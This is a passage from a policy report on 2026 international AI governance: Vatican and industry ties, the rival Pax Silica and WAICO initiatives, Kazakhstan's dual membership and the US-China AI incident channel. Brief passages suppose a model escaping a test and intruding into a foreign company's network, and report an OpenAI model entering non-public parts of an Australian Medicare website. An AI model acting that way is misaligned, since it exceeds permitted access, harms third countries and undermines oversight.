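
One later meeting came close to lobbying. Fudan University's *Pope Leo XIV's First AI Encyclical* (2026), citing POLITICO, reports that representatives of Meta, Google and Amazon briefly met Leo at an event on protecting children, then spent several hours behind closed doors with Vatican officials at the French Embassy to the Holy See. They discussed how the Holy See was preparing to deal with AI in the encyclical.

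Outsiders can't tell whether the companies changed the text, because Vatican officials declined to say who had contributed to it (Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia, 2026, *Pope Leo called AI an ‘instrument of domination, exclusion and death’*). Leo still calls for "robust legal frameworks" and independent oversight, and treats the concentration of data and power in a few private companies as a danger.

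Anthropic had the most visible role. Its co-founder Christopher Olah spoke at the launch on 25 May and sat three seats from the Pope, who thanked him almost as he would a head of state. Olah said the world needed "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". Some critics saw the invitation as a papal endorsement, but Brian Boyd of the Future of Life Institute compared it to an audience with a head of state, which recognizes someone's importance without endorsing them.

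Leo and Anthropic each stood to gain from the exchange. Olah acknowledged that every leading AI company, including his own, has incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. That supports Leo's argument that companies need outside supervision, although it did not commit Anthropic to any particular form of it. The Fudan scholars think the Holy See can give companies moral legitimacy. Anthropic had particular reason to want that legitimacy because it was suing the Trump administration, which had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology after a dispute over military use.

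Some people have ties to both the Vatican and the AI industry. Paolo Carozza, the Notre Dame lawyer who called the encyclical "a defining document for our era", also chairs Meta's Oversight Board. Such ties can help the Vatican understand the industry, but they also give skeptics reason to ask who is influencing whom.

The Vatican took a risk by giving the stage to one company, Anthropic, during its legal fight with the US government, because this could have looked like support for Anthropic's case. There is little evidence of lasting damage to the Vatican or Anthropic. Trump's quarrel with Leo had begun the month before the event, over Iran, and in late September Trump said he was planning to have dinner with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Vatican could still protect itself by disclosing its meetings with companies and inviting a Chinese developer to its next public event.

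### Two readings of one encyclical

No comparable approach from the Chinese government is on record, but some Chinese scholars have read the encyclical sympathetically. The Fudan University article, published in June, emphasizes the encyclical's warning about technology controlled by a few countries and companies, and concludes that developing countries should have more say in AI governance. It also calls for cooperation to "resist the formation of rival blocs" and for a balance between development and security, both familiar ideas from China's own initiatives.

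The scholars suggest that the Holy See may have its own interest in AI, as a way to renew its influence while younger people in Europe and North America drift away from the Church and its future depends more on Latin America and Africa. They don't speak for Beijing, but their article shows that Chinese academics can discuss the Pope's teaching favorably in public.

Benjamin Jensen, a defense specialist in Washington, drew quite different lessons from the same text. In CSIS's *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI*, he argues that Leo framed the debate better than American politicians had. He wants the United States to fund better tests of AI, trace mineral supply chains and combat disinformation, and he accuses the Chinese Communist Party of profiting from exploitative labor in those supply chains. He also praises Leo for looking past hypothetical rogue AI, which Jensen considers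 a distraction, though Leo's remarks in September don't fit that reading well.

The Fudan scholars found support for China's position in the encyclical, and Jensen found support for policies aimed partly against China. A broad moral text is easy to welcome because people with opposing positions can each find support in it. But praise from both countries would not mean their governments were ready to accept the same limit on AI.

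### Guterres in Shanghai

Guterres attended the signing of the WAICO agreement on 16 July 2026. China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) shows him talking with China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, after the ceremony. WAICO is outside the UN system, so his presence helped China present the organization as a UN partner rather than a competitor.

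Guterres's own reasons for going also have to be inferred. He wanted more help for developing countries, which is WAICO's main subject. WAICO's agreement also calls for convergence with the UN's work on AI, and staying away would have given him less chance to hold the new organization to that commitment. His attendance did not make the UN a member or bind it to the WAICO Council's decisions.

The American reaction is harder to trace. Four weeks later, a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post described a draft State Department letter that objected to membership in rival AI initiatives. The reported passages discuss governments that join such initiatives, but they do not mention the Secretary-General. The visit also cannot have caused American hostility to the UN's AI work, because the United States had voted against the Scientific Panel five months earlier.

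The visit may matter more for his successor as Secretary-General. One appearance at a founding ceremony is easy to defend as courtesy, but regular attendance at WAICO's meetings would be harder to justify in Washington unless the successor was equally willing to attend American-led ones.

### Switzerland and Singapore

Switzerland's case for hosting the 2027 AI summit rests partly on Geneva, where many international organizations already work. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI* also cites the country's practical approach to innovation, its trusted institutions and its habit of making decisions close to the people they affect. Digital Watch has a stake in the summit because it belongs to Diplo, a training and research organization that wants to contribute to it.

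Its proposal to apply existing rules on trade, human rights, intellectual property and security to AI, instead of writing entirely new ones, could appeal to both powers. It would suit an American government opposed to new global institutions. China could accept a larger role for the UN bodies in Geneva, since it calls the UN the main channel for AI governance. Switzerland is also on neither the Pax Silica list nor the list of 37 named WAICO signatories.

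A country's neutrality is useful only if other governments accept it. After Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions against Russia in 2022, Russia refused a Swiss offer to represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, saying Switzerland was no longer neutral. American export controls could put Switzerland in a similar position with China. If it adopted controls on AI chips aimed at China, Beijing might begin to doubt Geneva's neutrality.

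Singapore has a record of hosting difficult meetings. Xi met Taiwan's president, Ma Ying-jeou, there in 2015, and Trump met North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, there in 2018. Its standing depends less on formal neutrality than on being useful to everyone. *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026) says that Singapore courts both American and Chinese companies and has made itself a reference point for "responsible" data centers. But the paper also calls Singapore a longtime American security ally, and the country was one of the first seven signatories of Pax Silica.

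That signature could count against Singapore if it offered to host official US-China talks on AI, but it would not rule Singapore out. China took part in the UN Global Dialogue in Geneva although one co-chair came from El Salvador, a Pax Silica member. The other came from Estonia, a Pax Silica observer according to *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026) from Азаттык Азия, Radio Free Europe's Russian-language service for Central Asia. Beijing seems able to accept a chair from a country with American ties when the UN appoints the chair, but it might be more cautious if Singapore were choosing the agenda itself.

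### Kazakhstan signs twice

Kazakhstan is the only state known to belong to both Pax Silica and WAICO. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, from the London defense institute RUSI, still found no other in late October. The two membership lists also show no other shared member, though one WAICO member is unnamed.

Kazakhstan's President Tokayev did some of the courting himself. In 2025 he endorsed China's proposal for WAICO at a business council in Beijing, according to Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan supports China’s global AI cooperation plan*. That September he devoted his annual address to AI, and ten days later Kazakhstan created an AI ministry. The minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington on 25 June 2026 to sign the Pax Silica Declaration and the AI Opportunity statement. Three weeks later Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai.

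China gave Tokayev a prominent place at the World AI Conference the next day. He stood at Xi's right for the group photograph and sat beside him during the session. He spoke before Guterres and two prime ministers, opening his speech in Mandarin. Protocol officers settle these arrangements in advance, so the honor was deliberate.

Kazakhstan has economic reasons to work with both the United States and China. Oil provides about half of its export income, and the government hopes AI will improve public services and become an export industry, but the country can't make the chips it needs. It also borders Russia. An excerpt from a study by Harvard's Belfer Center describes "double-hedging", in which Kazakhstan leans towards China to protect itself against Russia, and towards the United States, Europe, Turkey and others to protect itself against both Russia and China.

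In return, Kazakhstan can offer minerals. It produced about 40% of the world's mined uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). Reactors can power AI data centers. One Kazakh plant also makes nuclear fuel pellets and products from beryllium, tantalum and niobium. In the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026), Madiyev says the country wants to process more of its minerals at home rather than mainly supply raw materials.

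The table compares what the two sides have supplied or planned. Its sources are RUSI, The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Prepares for China Investment Forum While Pursuing U.S. AI Ties* (2026) and Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026).

| | United States and its companies | China and its companies |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Nvidia chips in both national supercomputers; 100,000 processors planned for a site at Ekibastuz | Projects with Huawei; a role in the Ekibastuz site |
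| Models and research | Meta's published models, the basis of two Kazakh-language ones | A joint AI platform for scientific research; models for managing water |
| Money | $10 billion of planned investment at Ekibastuz | More than 70 commercial agreements with a stated value above $15 billion |
| Status | First member of Pax Silica in Central Asia | Founding member of WAICO; a seat beside Xi |

Much of the money is still only planned, so the totals don't show which power has contributed more. American technology seems harder to replace at the top end. Kazakhstan's first supercomputer was late because the country waited for an American export license for the chips.

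The two relationships are most likely to conflict in Ekibastuz, a center of coal mining and power generation and the site of the planned Data Center Valley. Firebird, an American developer that works with Nvidia, has agreements to build there, and the July deals with Chinese companies covered projects at the same site. A Chinese company could build a separate facility nearby without having access to the American chips. But if it supplied the network or had staff in the same buildings, Washington would have a plausible security reason to refuse a license.

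### Washington asks for a choice

American officials were at first relaxed about partners that also worked with China. In January 2026 Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica at the State Department, said he was not interested in a "purity test" for such partners. Wong and colleagues report him saying that the United States would "quickly run out of friends" if it insisted on one.

The State Department took a harder line in the draft letter that Reuters described on 14 August. The department addressed it to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity statement, a larger group than Pax Silica's members. It wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and that signatories can't combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. An unnamed American official told Reuters that a country could not credibly be a trusted partner in one technology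 ecosystem while joining China's rival vision. China's embassy in Washington objected to politicizing trade and technology.

The letter was an undated draft, and Reuters could not determine when the department would send it or whether the wording would change. In late August an American assistant secretary of state, Paul Kapur, reportedly raised the matter in Astana, Kazakhstan's capital, and called the two initiatives mutually exclusive. Азаттык Азия got that account from a regional news site, Cronos.Asia. Kazakhstan's reply is unknown. On 10 September The Times of Central Asia found no public evidence that Washington had formally required Kazakhstan to choose.

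Kazakhstan kept working with China in the meantime. Four days after the Reuters story, its academy of sciences agreed on the joint research platform with its Chinese counterpart. Tokayev then told Xinhua that AI must not become an instrument of "geopolitical confrontation and pressure", and that his approach matched China's. American projects also went ahead, and on 2 October Kazakhstan's main telecommunications company signed an initial agreement with Firebird for a data center. On 9 November, *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Kemelova, 2026) still described two partnerships.

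Wilder Alejandro Sánchez, a consultant in Washington who follows Central Asia, told Азаттык Азия that Kazakhstan was not wrong to join both but had miscalculated by not expecting American opposition. He thought the pressure could easily backfire. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer calls Pax Silica overdue but doubts that governments should have to bet on Trump policies that may not last.

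The two memberships don't yet conflict in any specific way. Neither group's founding text forbids members from joining the other, and WAICO was still in preparation in November, so its Council had adopted no standards for Kazakhstan to follow. The State Department's concern is more reasonable when it is about particular projects. The department could ask for conditions on who may enter a data center or service its equipment, which would protect the chips without making Kazakhstan leave WAICO.

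### India and the states with one signature

India joined the US-led Pax Silica during its own AI summit in February 2026 but has not joined the Chinese-led WAICO. As host, it still won support from both Washington and Beijing for the New Delhi Declaration, as well as American offers of help with AI.

Many governments want technology from both powers without joining both powers' groups. Uzbekistan belongs to WAICO, and a presidential aide, Bobur Khodjaev, said in August that it wanted America's advanced chips and models as well as China's cheaper open models, Eurasianet reported. The United Arab Emirates belongs to Pax Silica, and its assistant foreign minister for science and technology, Omran Sharaf, described the goal as "strategic autonomy" through work with trusted partners, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026).

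Wong and colleagues count Malaysia and Indonesia among the states that have not taken sides, although both had signed the WAICO agreement in July. Signing it has not cut them off from American technology. A data center campus on the Indonesian island of Batam is due to run 170,000 Nvidia processors from early 2027, and Malaysia's former trade minister said neutrality included buying chips from both Nvidia and Huawei.

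### What an intermediary can afford to accept

Hosts and moral authorities gain most from being courted when they have something that Washington and Beijing both need and can't easily find elsewhere. Kazakhstan's uranium fits that description better than the Vatican's moral authority, because a government can praise the Pope and ignore his advice with few consequences. Switzerland is somewhere in between, because Geneva is convenient but the two powers could meet in many other cities, including their own.

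Some benefits also leave a host more dependent than others. A supply of licensed chips is worth more than a place in a photograph but, unlike the photograph, it depends on continued approval. Each new data center therefore gives Kazakhstan more computing power and Washington more leverage over it. Chinese investment could create a similar dependence if the projects needed Chinese parts and maintenance.

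An intermediary also has to decide what role it wants. A country seeking investment can openly take it from both sides because nobody expects it to be impartial, but a mediator has to be more careful. Tokayev's statement that his approach matches Beijing's was useful in Shanghai, but it would make it harder to persuade American negotiators to accept Astana as a venue. Singapore would have the same difficulty with Beijing because it signed Pax Silica. The Pope's public disagreement with Trump may help him with China, provided that he is just as willing to criticize Chinese uses of AI.

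The clearest evidence of lost trust so far is that American officials have objected to Kazakhstan's second membership. But the United States has not said publicly what it would do if Kazakhstan kept both memberships. Expelling it from Pax Silica would endanger good relations with the supplier of more than a quarter of the uranium delivered to American reactors.

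## What do direct US-China talks settle that wider meetings do not?

American and Chinese officials can meet on AI without a pope or a neutral state to convene them. They held their first official talks in Geneva in May 2024, and their presidents have discussed AI at four meetings since. The main results so far are an affirmation that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons and an agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents. No UN body or AI summit has secured either commitment from both governments, but the official record covers each in only a sentence or so.

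### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The Geneva talks on 14 May 2024 followed an agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi in San Francisco the previous November. The talks produced no joint statement, project or rules. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, compares what each side said afterwards. American officials called the talks "candid and constructive", and Chinese officials called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". But the Americans also raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. China wanted the UN to play the central role in governing AI, a position the United States did not directly endorse.

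MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame a mismatch between the delegations. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

China involved technical agencies, including its science and industry ministries and its internet regulator, but Geopolitechs reports that they only supported the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania. The Chinese side seems to have treated AI as part of a wider effort to steady relations with Washington, as it had treated climate change, while the American side wanted a specialized channel on AI risks. As a result, American experts who came to talk about testing models faced diplomats mainly interested in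 the overall relationship, including chip controls.

The mismatch helps explain why the first meeting achieved little, but the change of government in the US better explains why no second meeting followed. The two sides never scheduled the next round after Trump returned to office in early 2025, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). His administration was lukewarm about safety talks, and negotiators focused on chips and computing power.

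Before the talks lapsed, Biden and Xi agreed on one point. At the APEC summit in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Two months earlier, China had not endorsed the REAIM summit's blueprint, mainly because of similar wording. Beijing may have objected to the exact words, or to accepting them in a text that many other countries would endorse, but it accepted a similar principle when the only other party was the United States.

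The Lima statement was not a formal agreement, and neither country made its policy depend on the other's. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the two governments negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement, because each already thought that keeping humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons was in its own interest. The statement also does not cover AI in early-warning systems, which could mislead the people who make that decision.

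### Why the talks restarted in 2026

Concern about an American AI model did more than diplomacy to restart the talks. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. Instead it gave selected organizations access so they could strengthen their defenses. The group grew to 150 organizations, none of them Chinese, in 15 countries, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. American officials now had a specific danger to discuss, and Chinese officials had reason to worry about a model their experts couldn't examine.

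Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. Trump was less definite, telling Fox News that the leaders had talked about guardrails but that these were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other".

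On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, said the presidents had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue. The White House had not formally announced one when Geopolitechs reported his remarks. In the remarks it reported, Guo spoke broadly about developing and governing AI and did not mention non-state actors or a protocol.

The scholars at Fudan University think Bessent's focus on criminals and terrorists gave the two governments a shared threat to discuss instead of their military rivalry. They also point to his plan to put American "best practices" and "U.S. values" into AI models and "roll those out to the world". The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, but Bessent's remark suggests that it still wants other countries to adopt American norms through these models.

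### One agreement with two names

Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, four days before Xi's visit to the White House. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents and kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry later called the meeting the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had held their first AI dialogue earlier, in Geneva.

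The two countries' senior economic officials had therefore taken over a subject that diplomats and technology specialists handled in 2024. Bessent speaks for the American side, and his counterpart in New York was He. A rumor had circulated in July that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership body. The delegations are better matched than they were in Geneva, but neither Bessent nor He is a technical expert. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that each side send senior officials with specialists from the relevant agencies. That advice matters even more when trade officials are in charge, because they could be tempted to use AI safety as a bargaining chip in tariff talks.

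Xi said in Washington on 24 September that the US and China had the capability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump, however, had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails.

Despite this, their governments published nearly identical commitments. The White House text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announces a channel for "SI incidents" and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the same purpose and channel but calls the technology AI throughout and puts the next exchange "in November".

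The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump uses the term for AI in general, so the wording may be only a matter of style. But many researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. If American officials reported only incidents with the most advanced models while Chinese officials expected to hear about any AI system, each side could think the other was hiding something. They could avoid this by listing the kinds of incident to report.

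According to the Chinese text, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum could help officers ask about an unexplained drone or cyberattack before responding, although it is not specifically about AI.

### Does the incident channel work?

There is no public evidence that the AI incident channel works yet. Bessent still described it as a plan at a dinner in New York on 10 November. He said it would allow rapid warnings about serious incidents, and that the dialogue would also cover human oversight and checks on advanced models before release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). China's published summary doesn't include human oversight or pre-release checks.

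A week later, neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or how the recipient should respond to a warning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) also found no separate date for the November exchange. The presidents met in Shenzhen two days after that article appeared, but it is unclear whether their conversation counted as the promised exchange.

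Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compared the plan with the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. He warned that unless the two governments agreed on when to give notice and how to respond, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese company's network, the company's engineers would see an intrusion from the United States and might reasonably suspect its government. A warning would help only if American officials learned of the accident in time, were willing to admit it and could reach a Chinese official who believed them.

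The developer would usually be the first to know about an accident, so a hotline between Washington and Beijing would be of little use if a company waited a week to tell its own government. Companies would have to report accidents quickly, including embarrassing ones. The American arrangement for early access to new models does not ensure this, because it is voluntary and covers the period before release rather than accidents afterwards.

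Direct US-China talks also leave a gap when an American AI system affects a third country. OpenAI said that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The company reported no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have alerted Australia, which would need its own arrangement with the United States, as would every other country.

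The two governments could solve some of these problems without a treaty. They could name officials who are on duty at all hours, agree on the first few facts every warning should contain, and send regular test messages to check that the channel works before anyone needs it.

### What Bessent said after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call to keep AI under human control. Trump also gave this warning in his APEC speech. The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached an understanding on military AI.

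In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent described the understanding in more than one way. He first said "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that a human must be involved before the launch of any "major military operation". A rule for every military decision would cover a drone choosing a single target, while a rule for major operations might not. Bessent also did not say whether a person would have to approve each attack or could give one order and leave the rest to the system.

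No written statement released after the talks includes the understanding, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). China described the two countries as keeping AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Xi had used the same phrase about AI in general in September, so the phrase does not confirm a specific promise about weapons. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

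The table shows how each government described the five meetings and how firm the evidence is.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Candid talks; concern about misuse of AI, including by China | Professional talks; objection to American restrictions | Separate readouts |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | Affirmation by both presidents |
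| Beijing, May 2026 | A protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors | A government-to-government dialogue on AI | American interviews; a Chinese spokesman's statement |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an incident channel | An "AI Dialogue" and an incident channel | Closely matching written texts |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions | AI always under human control | Bessent's interview; no written military agreement |

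The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the Lima statement because it could cover conventional weapons, but the evidence for it is much weaker. In the same week, the United States helped block negotiations on a treaty covering autonomous weapons. It was apparently willing to agree with China on human involvement in military decisions, but not to negotiate binding rules with more than a hundred other states.

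Bessent said this agreement had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The two governments seem able to cooperate on one danger while competing over nearly everything else, but it is too early to know whether that cooperation will survive a serious incident.

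### What unofficial talks contribute

Private experts have met more regularly than officials. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing have held a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) credit these meetings with helping to prepare the Geneva talks. Brookings also publishes their work, so they may be inclined to favor the series, but its dates fit their account.

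The experts kept meeting after the official talks lapsed. In 2026 Brookings published a report from the series on a common understanding of AI risks from non-state actors, the subject Bessent emphasized in Beijing. When officials returned to the subject, experts from both countries had already worked out some of the terms, though the overlap does not prove that Bessent got the idea from the report.

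The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists rather than security specialists. They began in Britain in October 2023, and participants have included Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel, and Andrew Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists. In Beijing in March 2024, the group called for "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval, helping people build weapons of mass destruction and deceiving its developers. In Venice that September, its members asked governments to prepare together for AI emergencies.

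Two months after the Beijing meeting, ministers at the Seoul AI summit named some of the same dangers in a statement that China did not endorse. Leading Chinese scientists had already accepted limits that their government was not ready to endorse. Meetings like the one in Beijing can show that experts in both countries understand a danger in the same way, but neither government has to act on what the experts agree.

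### How much should the official talks attempt?

American specialists disagree about what direct US-China talks could settle. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks the talks could set up a crisis mechanism and define red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation.

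MacCarthy and Schonander consider both plans too ambitious for now. They want experts to compare how they test models for a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks, help with weapons and failures in critical infrastructure. Each side would adopt precautions because it found them useful, without demanding anything in return. The agenda would exclude chip controls, Chinese access to American models and pressure on China's open models.

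Comparing methods has the better chance of surviving a quarrel over trade or Taiwan, because neither side would have made a concession that it could withdraw. But some precautions require time or money, and a company that delays a model for further tests may lose customers to a foreign rival that does not. Comparing methods can't solve that problem, and at some point the governments would have to discuss which precautions each would take if the other took them too.

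The two governments have gone a little further than a technical exchange. In July MacCarthy and Schonander suggested that the two sides might contact each other between meetings about urgent developments, and in September the presidents agreed to set up a channel for that purpose. The governments have not announced any red lines.

The talks also give each government information about the other. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former American officials who said the talks offered valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That insight may reassure skeptics in Washington, but it could make Beijing reluctant to send its best engineers. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting by sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

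### What happens to everyone else?

Direct talks between the United States and China can help wider meetings by settling a point that has blocked agreement on a larger text. If the two countries agreed on what counts as a serious AI incident, the co-chairs of the UN Global Dialogue could propose that definition to the other 191 member states.

MacCarthy and Schonander think the bilateral talks could eventually grow into a wider network of technical agencies. The existing network of AI safety institutes could be a model, although it excluded China at first. They would keep any new forum away from regulation, and separate from WAICO and from the G7's idea of an American-led coalition on AI rules. That would make it easier for Washington to join the forum but limit what smaller countries could ask of it.

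The disadvantage for those countries is that they would have no part in writing the definition. The United States and China might leave out harms that matter more elsewhere, such as failures in a language that neither government's testers speak. They could also agree to keep private an incident that affected another country.

European and developing-country officials have said little in public about the bilateral talks. Many of their governments backed the UN Scientific Panel in February despite American objections, which suggests that they would not accept a bilateral deal as a substitute for the UN process. Their support for the panel does not mean they oppose US-China talks, and they have good reason to want the two powers to avoid an accident.

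US and Chinese presidents already use wider meetings to see each other. Biden and Xi made their nuclear statement at an APEC summit, and Trump and Xi discussed military AI at another. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two countries promised in September to support each other's hosting of APEC and the G20, and both presidents intended to attend. Although the two countries compete over where the world discusses AI, they can evidently cooperate as hosts when each wants the other to come.

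This arrangement could make the larger meetings ceremonial. The other APEC leaders could not amend the understanding on military AI or ask for it in writing. But the summit gave the presidents a reason to meet less than two months after Washington. Without it, they might not have reached the understanding. To keep other governments involved, the United States and China could publish their incident criteria, warn any third country affected by an incident, and report on the channel when the UN Global Dialogue meets in May 2027.

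Trump and Xi are due to meet next in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, to which the United States has not invited South Africa.

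## Does competition between conveners help or fragment safety coordination?

Before most of today's forums existed, scholars were arguing about whether AI needs one international organization or several. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) look for an answer in the history of trade, climate and environmental agreements. They describe a scale from a single umbrella body with authority over an issue to a patchwork of separate organizations.

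### One organization or many

The World Trade Organization (WTO) shows how much influence a central body can have. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Without such a body, agreements can work against each other. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, governments encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. They took nearly three decades to agree on an amendment to address this. A central body is also easier for small countries to take part in, because they can send their few experts to one set of meetings.

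But central bodies are slow to set up and slow to act. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to negotiate a 26% cut in tariffs. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to negotiate a 38% cut. Cihon and his co-authors expected AI to be especially difficult because a few states and companies have much more at stake and know much more than everyone else. A central body can also fail all at once, or survive without achieving anything and get in the way of better efforts.

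A convener also has to choose between many members and strict rules. In China's own diplomacy, for example, about 100 states took part in the group of friends on AI capacity-building, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, but only 38 had signed the WAICO agreement by November 2026.

Forum shopping, or choosing the venue most likely to produce the outcome one wants, can help or hurt. Rich countries moved negotiations on intellectual property from the UN's trade and development body to another UN agency and then to the WTO, despite protests from developing countries. Campaigners against landmines also changed forums and secured a treaty banning them. Cihon and colleagues note that the United States has led most of the successful moves, so forum shopping benefits strong states more than weak ones.

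They didn't recommend either centralization or fragmentation outright. They concluded that a badly designed central body would be worse than fragmentation, and that governments should watch whether the existing bodies contradict one another, work together and fill gaps. They also warned that centralization might solve the wrong problem, because the problem "may not be structural, but geopolitical".

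### Newer arguments

The idea of a single agency returned in 2023, when OpenAI's cofounders proposed one modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most advanced AI, and Guterres supported the idea. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted instead that several institutions would do different jobs. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) favored that outcome in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, arguing that only distributed cooperation can respond to the pace of AI development.

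Having several forums also gives smaller states more choice. The Bennett School's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026) describes how ASEAN works with American, Chinese and Indian initiatives at the same time so that no single power dominates. It also argues that countries can make their systems work together without adopting the same law, because the effect of rules matters more than their form.

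A big country can also join one forum while rejecting another. The Trump administration opposes a UN role in governing AI but still takes part in a network of government testing institutes. If one organization had handled both governance and testing, the administration might have left it. On the other hand, a forum survives a big country's departure only if someone else will run it. Nobody took over the American declaration on military AI after 2025, and the work stopped.

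In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) is skeptical of the whole debate. He reviews a 2025 book in which Maas, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, develops the case for working with a fragmented system, and he calls the book's treatment of overlapping institutions "very glass-half full". He points out that governments and companies, which writers on AI governance often group together as "we", hold different kinds of power and may not want the same thing. Governments control markets and chip exports, while a few companies decide what to build, how fast and with what safeguards. Having one forum or many will not change those decisions unless the people who make them have a reason to listen.

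### What researchers have counted

Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg coded more than a hundred AI governance institutions in a 2025 study and, according to Guey and colleagues, found no hierarchy, a concentration in Europe and little division of labor. The limited division of labor supports the complaint about duplication, since bodies without distinct jobs are likely to repeat each other's work.

Guey and colleagues' own study of fifteen bodies and texts is smaller but covers newer ones. They gave each a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for how strongly it emphasizes sovereignty, development, openness, rights and safety. They then added the first three scores and subtracted the last two, so the total can range from −2 to +3. They scored breadth of membership separately, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to every state.

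| Body or text | Orientation | Breadth |
|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Seoul AI summit | −0.5 | 0.55 |
| Bletchley AI summit | −1.0 | 0.60 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | −1.0 | 0.25 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | −1.5 | 0.30 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 |

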